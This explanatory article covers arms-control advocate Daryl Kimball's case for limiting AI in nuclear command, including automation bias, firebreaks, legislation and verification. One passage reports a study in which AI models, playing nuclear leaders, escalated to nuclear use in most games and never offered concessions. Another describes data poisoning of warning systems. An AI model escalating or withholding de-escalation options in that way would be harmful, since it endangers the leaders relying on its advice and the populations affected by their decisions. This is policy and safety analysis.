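# Daryl Kimball on keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

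## Who is Daryl Kimball, and what is the dispute about AI and nuclear launch?

Daryl G. Kimball is an American arms control advocate. Since September 2001 he has directed the Arms Control Association, a nonpartisan membership organisation in Washington, and published its monthly magazine, *Arms Control Today*. He argues that only humans should be allowed to decide to use nuclear weapons, and that this rule is necessary but not enough. A president can keep the final word and still decide based on what software has selected, summarised or recommended. Very few people argue for a machine that launches by itself, so most of the dispute is about software's role in informing the decision.

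Kimball worked on older nuclear issues for about three decades before he also took up AI. According to his Arms Control Association staff page, *Daryl G. Kimball, Executive Director*, he earned a degree in political science and diplomacy from Miami University of Ohio in 1986 and joined Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, in 1989. There he ran campaigns against nuclear weapons production and testing. He led the non-governmental push for the 1992 law that suspended American nuclear tests, for its extension in 1993, and for a "zero-yield" treaty, which would forbid nuclear explosions of any size. The United Nations endorsed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

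Kimball headed the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an alliance of 17 American organisations, from 1997 to 2001. The Arms Control Association's *50 Years of History and Accomplishments* records that the coalition's largest campaign failed to win the Senate's approval for the test ban treaty. He then moved to the association, where his work has included the 2010 New START treaty with Russia and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In 2009 he told a conference of US Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs the American nuclear forces, that nuclear weapons should serve only to deter other states from using theirs. He still argues for this, now partly as a way to address the risks of AI.

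The association began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and became independent a year later. Its founders included former officials who had negotiated the first nuclear treaties. Its staff brief reporters, lobby Congress and write analyses. Its magazine, *Arms Control Today*, publishes guest authors as well as staff, so a proposal in it is not always Kimball's.

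### From sensor warning to launch order

The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask generals for advice but needs no one's consent, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of Congress. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, computers, links and procedures that support this decision. American NC3 has about 250 separate systems by some estimates, and the CRS's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an official estimate of $154 billion for maintaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034.

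Suppose Russia fires missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the launches, and ground radars track the missiles. A warning system compares data from the two kinds of sensor, which work on different physical principles, so a fault in one is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. The president then joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the top military commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these plans or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. The president then uses codes on a card to prove their identity, the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and the forces prepare to launch.

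Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes of that time to take in the information and decide, because the mechanical steps would take up the rest.

That figure applies when a president wants to fire before incoming warheads destroy American missiles or the command system. A president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive. Critics of firing quickly point to the false warnings of the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it within half an hour. Defenders reply that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. This disagreement is older than the one about AI, but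 it bears on it because much of the demand for faster software comes from wanting to be able to fire quickly.

Software is already used at the front of this chain. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, brought together 30 people from government, universities and policy institutes to go through NC3 part by part. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that older, rule-based AI merges data from several command centres for early warning. Participants considered that use low-risk, along with predicting when equipment needs maintenance. They worried more about planning, targeting and decision support. Months before any crisis, AI could help write the war plans that end up in the president's book. During the emergency conference, it could forecast the adversary's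 next move or rank the possible replies. At the end of the chain, it could help verify that an order is genuine.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far the American military has moved along that list. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. But the command does much more than prepare for nuclear launch, and the statement does not link AI to any step in the sequence. The federation's workshop could not establish from public reporting whether NC3 uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

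A human is *in the loop* when a system cannot act until a person has selected and authorised the action. A human is *on the loop* when the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If a computer could start a launch that the president had two minutes to cancel, the president would be on the loop. A *decision-support system* is software that sorts information or proposes options for a person who makes the decision. Kimball finds a rule requiring a human in the loop too weak because the person deciding stays in the loop however much the software has shaped the choice. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" concerns weapons that engage specific targets and hardly applies to a president weighing a warning. Seven nuclear-armed governments have endorsed human control of nuclear use in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and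 Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), but they have not agreed on a definition of it.

### What Kimball would forbid

Kimball gave his fullest account of his position in a speech on 14 July 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). He called on the nuclear-armed states to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and to build in automatic barriers, or "firebreaks", against escalation without human approval. For example, he said that algorithms that assist early warning and launch systems should stay "physically disconnected" from launch authority, and that AI-assisted software should not select targets for nuclear war plans or do "adaptive" targeting, which means working out new strikes after a nuclear war has begun. He does not ask for a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

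The first example assumes AI will assist early warning and forbids only a connection that would let a warning trigger a launch. The second is stricter than the human-in-the-loop rule because it would exclude the software even if a general reviewed each target and the president approved the plan. On targeting, Kimball is also stricter than the Federation of American Scientists, which put launch authority off limits but treated targeting as a high-risk use that needed more study.

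Many uses of AI fall between the two examples. Software that condenses intelligence reports for the emergency conference, for instance, selects no targets and has no link to the missiles. Kimball warns about such software at length but does not list it among the things to prohibit. He is also not always equally specific. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial for the magazine's September issue, Kimball (2026) objected to the "unconstrained" use of AI tools and to their "reckless integration", and proposed technical talks on firebreaks, but left out the ban on targeting software.

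### How the association came to the subject

The argument Kimball made in 2026 had appeared six years earlier in his magazine, *Arms Control Today*, in an article by Michael Klare. Klare, who taught peace and world security studies at a group of Massachusetts colleges until 2018, wrote a series on new military technologies for the magazine between December 2018 and December 2020. Kimball had conceived the series, called "Arms Control Tomorrow". The article most directly about nuclear launch is *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020), named after the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

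Klare began by noting that the Pentagon had requested $7 billion for NC3 for fiscal year 2021, more than for any single new missile, bomber or submarine. He wrote that none of the plans resembled Skynet and that humans might well keep the final authority to launch, but that machines would largely assess the enemy's moves and narrow down the possible replies. He also pointed to a Pentagon project to join the sensors of all the armed services in one network, built first for conventional war. General John Hyten, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, had said that this network and NC3 were "intertwined".

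The analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the website *War on the Rocks* that missiles now arrive too fast for the existing nuclear command system, and that the United States might need an AI that "detects, decides, and directs" nuclear forces with responses fixed in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the military, rejected the idea outright at a conference in September 2019.

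Klare countered such proposals with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who received an electronic warning of an American missile attack in September 1983. Petrov doubted the warning and correctly told his superiors that it was a computer error. The case supports Klare's point that a person can doubt a signal that a machine would pass on. But the outcome depended heavily on one officer's temperament, so the case also offers little reassurance about relying on humans in the loop.

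Kimball drew on this article in his 2026 speech, where a sentence about leaders who receive a menu of responses devised by algorithms follows Klare's almost word for word. He said that research by Klare and Xiaodon Liang, a senior policy analyst at the association, "very much informed" the speech.

In February 2023 the association published a revised version of Klare's articles as a report, *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023). It covered autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and automated command, and recommended measures that progress from public education through talks among experts to formal agreements. Klare granted that some of these technologies might bring military benefits, and said the report was meant to correct a public discussion weighted towards those benefits. *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023), a second report, followed in May. In it Shannon Bugos, then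 a senior policy analyst at the association, discussed strategies for reducing the risks.

Nuclear command was the subject of one of the six chapters in Klare's report, and by 2026 the association had a separate programme on it. Shanahan, by then retired, wrote a guest article for the magazine in September 2025, and the association booked him for a public briefing a year later. Liang coordinates the Firebreaks project, which the association runs with two partner institutes, and is the contact for its fact sheet on the human in the loop. Colleagues and guests therefore do most of the detailed work, which Kimball has commissioned, drawn together and taken to governments.

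### The assembly at Castel Gandolfo

Kimball gave his July speech at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which met from 14 to 16 July 2026. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' federation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, initiated the event together with an existing assembly of laureates. The Vatican hosted the first two days in the grounds of the papal summer residence at Castel Gandolfo, and participants signed their declaration at Rome's city hall on the third, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026).

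More than 200 people took part. They included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, for *Arms Control Today*, that religious leaders, nuclear weapons experts and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attended. Kimball contributed reporting to that article, so its account comes partly from a participant. He spoke on the panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, with speakers including the physicist Andre Geim, the Ukrainian human rights lawyer Oleksandra Matviichuk, Jason Pruet of OpenAI and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment.

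The resulting text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is usually called the Rome Declaration. The signatories state that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They ask for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for each nuclear state to review how well its forces would withstand unauthorised control or manipulation by AI. They also want nuclear states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and give up launching on warning, which would ease the ten-minute problem without any change to software. Beyond nuclear weapons, they want governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development possible, and they oppose fully automated self-improvement of AI systems unless people can monitor and halt it.

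The treaty request has a gap because the declaration does not define "reckless". A government could sign such a treaty and keep using AI to choose targets, believing that it was complying. The treaty would need specifics like Kimball's two examples from the opening day. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a partner in the Firebreaks project, called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules.

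The organisers drew different conclusions from the danger. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the board of the physicians' group, said in IPPNW's press release *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that AI integration is well underway and cannot be reversed, so the weapons themselves must be abolished. Kimball wants disarmament too, but he thinks governments can still decide where in NC3 AI may be used, and he wants them to start before the larger negotiations succeed.

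## Why does Kimball say that a human in the loop is not enough?

The human-in-the-loop rule covers only the moment when a president decides whether to order a nuclear strike. Kimball objects that AI can cause harm before then. It can change what the president sees, how long the president has to think and which responses are available, or it can make the crisis worse. In his July 2026 speech, Kimball called the rule "clearly insufficient" to prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause. His September editorial added that governments have no way to hold each other to it. The concern about accidents is more fundamental, because it would remain even if every government followed the rule.

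Some people think the danger is overstated because no government will hand a launch decision to a machine. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the US Air Force insisted that a human, the president, will always make the decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal decision procedures. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of machines launching missiles draws attention away from more realistic threats.

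Kimball can accept nearly all of this. What divides him from his critics is how much danger remains once everyone has ruled out delegation.

### The 1983 false alarm, with software added

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning of five American missiles. A satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for the missiles, according to NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines*. The following version is an illustration with invented details and does not describe any real system.

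Suppose the same sunlight fools a satellite today, during a tense week. Software combines the five tracks with radar returns, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements. Its developers trained it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. The duty officer sees only "attack under way, 97% confidence." A second program starts from that assessment and ranks three possible responses, each with a forecast of the enemy's next move. The president joins the emergency call with about six minutes to decide.

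This arrangement satisfies the rule because a person still decides. But that person has lost several grounds for doubt. Someone looking at the raw tracks might notice that there are only five missiles, which would be a strange way to start a nuclear war, but a confidence score can hide that. Waiting for more evidence may not be among the three replies. If the president asks for a second opinion, it may come from the same software.

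The score could mislead when the sources that agree are not independent. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one night in 100. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong on the same night only once in 10,000 nights, so their agreement is strong evidence. But if the second source is instead an intelligence summary that software wrote from the satellite's data, it will be wrong whenever the satellite is, which is one night in 100. The officer still sees two sources that agree, but false agreement is now 100 times as common.

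Software might also have made 1983 safer by recognising sunlight on clouds and discarding the alarm before Petrov saw it. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, list greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities of new technology, and Shanahan grants that better early warning could be stabilising. False alarms that nobody anticipated are harder to handle. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

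### What reaches the person deciding

Klare and Liang had already explained the data problem in *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), an Arms Control Association issue brief that anticipates much of Kimball's speech. An algorithm can "overfit", meaning it learns patterns peculiar to its training data and applies them where they don't hold. In their example, a warning system trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks mistakes a conventional strike, or a single demonstration explosion, for the start of a nuclear assault. They thought it was too early to rely on such algorithms even for analysing patterns in early warning. Kimball's later position is less strict, since he would let AI assist early warning.

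An enemy could also cause such errors deliberately. In "data poisoning", an attacker secretly alters the data that a system learns from, so that it later misinterprets new data. Klare and Liang add that a state may take chances it would otherwise avoid because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that its poisoning has worked. Kimball warns that AI would also give attackers more ways into nuclear command systems during a crisis. Shanahan points out that an adversary could target the leaders themselves, for instance with faked audio or video of officials.

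Kimball is concerned about speed in the preparation of war plans as well as in the final order. Conventional war gives some sense of how much AI can change this work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed twenty people, compared with more than 2,000 support staff for the older cell. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days.

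Software that cuts an assessment from four minutes to one could give the president three more minutes to think. Kimball expects militaries to act faster instead, and the Pentagon's talk of "decision advantage" gives him some reason to expect this. But he offers no evidence from nuclear planning that it has happened.

He also argues that leaders under stress will trust a machine over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues measured this bias in 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser then usually recommended an answer, and the cadet could change their own. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random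 whether its advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

The result partly contradicts Kimball. Cadets switched their answers a little over half as often as the public did, and were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain this, though their experiment can't prove it. If they are right, training can reduce automation bias.

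The cadets switched about as often for a human adviser as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), even though that label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Software near nuclear command would presumably come with its makers' strongest assurances. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. A warning system with a perfect record would therefore be especially hard to doubt when it failed. Cadets sorting aircraft for a small course bonus are also a poor stand-in for a president, who need not have had the cadets' training.

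People can also trust machines too little. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system. Kimball does not discuss this kind of error.

People can resist automation bias only if they know that advice came from a machine, and Shanahan is most concerned about leaders who don't know. An assessment based partly on a program that interprets satellite images, or on a chatbot's first draft, may reach nuclear decision-makers with no mention of AI. Errors can also grow as they pass from one system to the next. Kimball took his warning about "false confidence" in a picture assembled from many data sources from this article. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is concentrating its adoption of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work,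 which are mostly the neighbouring systems that Shanahan has in mind.

Shanahan went further at the association's Washington event a year later. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), he said that the most consequential risks may come from indirect effects, such as AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from AI having direct authority over weapons. In his view, the most advanced models worsen automation bias and also bring something more insidious, which he called "epistemic capture". The phrase suggests a leader whose whole view of a crisis comes through AI. Telling that leader to question the software would do little good, because the facts needed to question it would also come from the software.

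### Can software forecast the enemy's reply?

Presidents already choose from prepared war plans, which are carried in the nuclear "football". Kimball objects to algorithms writing the options during a crisis. In the editorial, he warns that commanders under pressure may receive lists of options that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions".

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes the strongest case for such software. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, starts from a problem that planners face with or without AI: how far can the United States go in a war with China before China uses a nuclear weapon? He proposes a model built on profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed aims, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. Asked about a conventional strike that destroys a naval base on Hainan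 island, it might give these odds:

| Chinese response | Probability in Peters's invented example |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters would also use the model after a Chinese nuclear strike, to estimate which American nuclear response was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to widen it. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several. He argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can.

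Peters agrees with Kimball that humans must make the decision. They disagree about the second use, which comes close to the "adaptive" targeting that Kimball wants governments to prohibit. The disagreement depends on whether anyone could check the forecasts. In the Hainan example, the forecast chance of a nuclear response is 12%, and a president might act differently if the true figure were 2% or 40%. No nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so nobody can test the model against past cases. Peters himself describes these situations as largely unprecedented.

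That objection applies to human forecasters too. Planners already guess at how China would react with just as little evidence, and a model would at least make its assumptions and odds explicit. Kimball concedes that the few people with authority to order nuclear use may behave irrationally. His case against the software would be stronger if he compared it with those people and their advisers as well as with the reliability that nuclear operations ideally require.

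*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some evidence of how current models handle a nuclear crisis. At King's College London, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

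Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less violent action, but a rule that simulated accidents by randomly making players' actions more violent raised it to all-out war.

Two other results are more relevant to Kimball's menus. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A president facing incoming missiles would also have a very short deadline. The models could make any of eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did. An AI adviser that behaved the same way might rank concessions last or leave them off the menu.

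The 95% figure still doesn't estimate what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's scoring rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. According to the critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, the simulated accidents could only make things worse, and about 86% of games had at least one. No people played the same games, so there is no human rate for comparison. The models also acted as leaders, without staff or links to real sensors or procedures, while Peters wants a model that advises people.

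Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He also thinks simulations like his could become useful to strategists if researchers check them against human behaviour, a view fairly close to Peters's. But GPT-5.2's behaviour changed under a deadline, so buyers of such a tool could find that a model that seemed cautious in testing does not stay cautious in a crisis.

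Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who joined the panel at the association's September event, weighs the risks of AI against its benefits in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He sees gains in planning and in predicting when equipment will need repair, but puts avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgement first. Kimball's speech lists eight risks and mentions benefits mostly as claims by the military or by AI advocates.

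Yet Lin shares many of Kimball's fears. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Information overload complicates Kimball's position, because the obvious remedy is software that condenses the information, and that software can also filter out the reason to doubt an alarm.

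### Dangers outside the decision room

Some of the risks on Kimball's list can arise before any leader considers using a nuclear weapon, so a rule about who makes that decision applies too late to prevent them. One such risk is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share networks and sensors.

Klare and Liang imagine two nuclear-armed states at the start of a war, one planning limited strikes on the other's conventional forces. Human planners would normally check whether a target also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Badly designed or trained planning software might give that check too little weight and propose striking a command site that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. An officer could approve the strike in good faith, and the enemy could mistake it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Kimball adds that a cyberattack on a shared network could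 cause the same misunderstanding.

Using AI to find an opponent's nuclear forces is also dangerous. Deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. Klare and Liang expect the truck-mounted missiles to become vulnerable first, as drone swarms search for them and algorithms combine radar, satellite and electronic data. A state that fears losing its missiles might add warheads, prepare to launch on warning or, as Kimball stresses, strike first in a crisis.

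*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* casts doubt on whether an attacker would risk a disarming strike. The attacker would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on technology that nobody could fully test beforehand, and a few surviving missiles could still destroy its cities. This is a good reason to think that a cautious leader would not attempt it. But it is less reassuring to the state under surveillance, which might move to launching on warning merely because it suspected that the other side could find its missiles.

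Kimball warns in his editorial that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He cites one event as evidence, writing that India "launched such an attack" during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he gives no source.

India struck deep inside Pakistan during the conflict of 7 to 10 May 2025. According to The Week's *Evolution of India's defence* (2026), a BrahMos missile fired from a fighter aircraft hit the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, destroying command facilities among other things. Missiles, along with Harop and Harpy drones, then damaged bases and other military sites at Sargodha and elsewhere. These drones are loitering munitions, weapons with some autonomy that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. India's Press Information Bureau confirms that loitering munitions destroyed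 radar and missile systems.

The rest of the claim lacks support. Suspicion of a nuclear target centred on Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, but Air Power Asia's *IAF Set the New Narrative, Hitting Major Military Targets Deep Across Pakistan* (2026) found no evidence that Indian strikes had hit underground nuclear sites there. Nur Khan could count as nuclear-related because of its command facilities, but the weapon reported there was a missile launched by a fighter, not an autonomous drone. As for AI, Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, credits the precision of India's strikes to intelligence, surveillance, decoys and loitering munitions. An Indian newspaper headline in a digest from DRDO, the country's defence research organisation, links AI to stopping Pakistan's aerial attacks, not to India's strikes.

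The public record therefore does not show that India used AI-targeted autonomous weapons against Pakistani nuclear sites, and Kimball should not have stated it as fact. But one nuclear-armed state did send loitering munitions against another's air defences, and the alarm over Kirana Hills shows how quickly people can suspect that a conventional strike has hit something nuclear.

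## What limits does Kimball want on nuclear AI and autonomous weapons?

Kimball wants binding rules on AI in nuclear operations because governments can change their own policies at any time. By mid-2026 the US Congress had endorsed human control of nuclear launch only as a statement of policy. Some members have been trying since 2023 to add a prohibition, and their drafts differ in ways that are important to Kimball's request.

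### From a policy to a prohibition

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and three colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), and members of both parties backed the idea in the House. The bill would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon, or selecting or engaging targets for a nuclear launch, with any autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control." It defined that term as human control over selecting and engaging targets and over the time, location and manner of use.

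The bill's provision on targets resembles Kimball's proposal but covers less. It used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. Kimball would also forbid software that recommends targets to a human planner. The bill's ban would probably not have applied to that software, because it does not engage targets itself.

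The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee on 1 May 2023, the day Markey introduced it. ProPublica's tracking page of the same title (2023) shows no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Kimball does not appear to have endorsed it publicly. The Arms Control Association's website listed a news story, *Bipartisan US Bill Aims to Prevent AI From Launching Nuclear Weapons*, without taking a position. The association did appeal to its supporters in August 2024, in *Keep a 'Human in the Loop' on Nuclear Weapons Decisions* (2024).

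Congress then took a milder step. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A funding ban would have made it unlawful to spend money on a particular use of AI, whereas Section 1638 leaves the government to decide how to apply the principle. The human actions it requires also come after the president has decided, but Kimball worries most about what happens before.

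According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, the Trump administration promised more than that in May 2026, when it pledged to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. But the pledge appears in a report to a treaty conference, and any later administration could abandon it without asking Congress.

A prohibition came up again in June 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would categorically ban using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. Liang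 thought the Senate's rules faced an uncertain path through the full Congress.

In his July speech Kimball called "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate. He also said that the heads of AI companies could not be relied on, because they profit from the technology's spread. Events earlier that year partly support him. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, from which Markey's bill took its definition. But the nuclear promise has survived a change of president, so Kimball's argument about it concerns what a future leader might do. A US statute would be only a partial answer, since Congress could repeal it and it would not bind Russia or China. He therefore also wants international agreements.

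### Barriers inside the command system

Kimball's most concrete proposal is to keep warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. In a 2024 Arms Control Association brief, Klare and Liang explain that a person would have to carry the warning system's reports to the command system, so a false alarm could not pass from one to the other by itself. They also advised the United States to reproduce the old system's layers of human oversight as it modernises, and to leave out software functions it does not need, because complexity creates failures that nobody can predict.

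The automated firebreaks that Kimball wants against escalation would be much harder to build than physically disconnecting systems, because a program has to recognise escalation in order to block it. The program may mistake a strike on a command post that serves both conventional and nuclear forces for an ordinary conventional strike. Neither Kimball's speech nor his editorial explains how an automated firebreak would tell the two apart.

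Kimball's two limits on targeting apply at different times. Planners choose targets for prepared war plans in peacetime, when they have months to do it by hand, so a ban on AI would mainly give them more work. "Adaptive" targeting happens after nuclear weapons have exploded, when the prepared plans may no longer suit the situation. Commanders would then be most tempted to use fast software and least able to check it, so the ban matters more there and militaries are more likely to resist it.

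Both limits leave unclear where target selection begins. Suppose image-recognition software finds a new missile silo and an officer adds it to the target list. The officer chose the target, but only from the sites the software had found. A workable rule would have to specify whether it covers software that finds and ranks possible targets, or only software that picks them.

The Firebreaks project is meant to turn ideas like these into usable policy. The association runs it with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funds it. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations in this field as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to have specialists draw up specific policy options and then test them in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. These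 exercises concern the American system. Afterwards, the partners will ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same policies could work there.

The project's page still describes the menu as forthcoming and lists no finished recommendations. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine, calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

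Exercises can expose flaws in a safeguard but can't prove that it will work. In his 2025 article, Shanahan wrote that no existing model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considered exercises crucial but insufficient.

### What a gap in the wiring cannot do

In the imagined repeat of the 1983 false alarm, a gap in the wiring would keep the software from launching anything. But an officer could still pass on its report, and the president could order a strike through the proper channels, even though every barrier had worked as designed.

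In September 2026, Shanahan distinguished nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, which also includes the hardware and software that make this possible. Advanced AI can affect both, in very different ways. Disconnecting the warning software protects these systems but does not keep AI from affecting the president's judgement.

Banning AI from targeting would partly address this problem by keeping some software-written options away from the president. Kimball proposes no comparable limit on software that interprets sensor data or summarises intelligence, and he may be right not to. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Banning AI from these systems could leave leaders with worse information.

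A rule against connecting warning software directly to the missiles is still worth having. It would stop an accident that could kill millions, and it has few drawbacks beyond the time a person needs to pass on a warning. But hardly anyone proposes such a connection, so the rule would mostly prevent something that governments already say they will not do.

### Could anyone check?

Kimball has also proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze their long-range missile launchers and bombers at current numbers. By his figures, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain have about 96 between them. Rivals could check such a freeze largely by satellite, but they couldn't inspect software that way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*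 warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

On-site inspections would have other problems. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret systems a state owns, and what they learned could help an attacker. Engineers could also change the software the day after an inspection. It is easier to confirm that a cable is missing than to confirm how a program behaves, but a suspicious rival could never rule out a second, hidden link.

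Kimball instead asked nuclear-armed states in his speech to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and the precautions they take. The group could discuss the dangers and consider further limits. His September editorial also proposed independent audits "to ensure that best practices are being followed", but didn't specify who would carry them out or who would see the results.

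A state would have to work out its own rules before reporting them, and other governments could then ask about specific points in the report. The report would not prove that the state was keeping its word, but the state would have to explain itself if an accident or a leak later contradicted what it had reported.

Kimball's rule against connecting warning software to missiles could survive without verification far more easily than his ban on adaptive targeting software. A state would endanger itself by connecting the two, so it has its own reason to comply even if nobody is watching. But a military that thinks AI targeting would help it fight a nuclear war gains from cheating, and it will suspect its rivals of doing the same.

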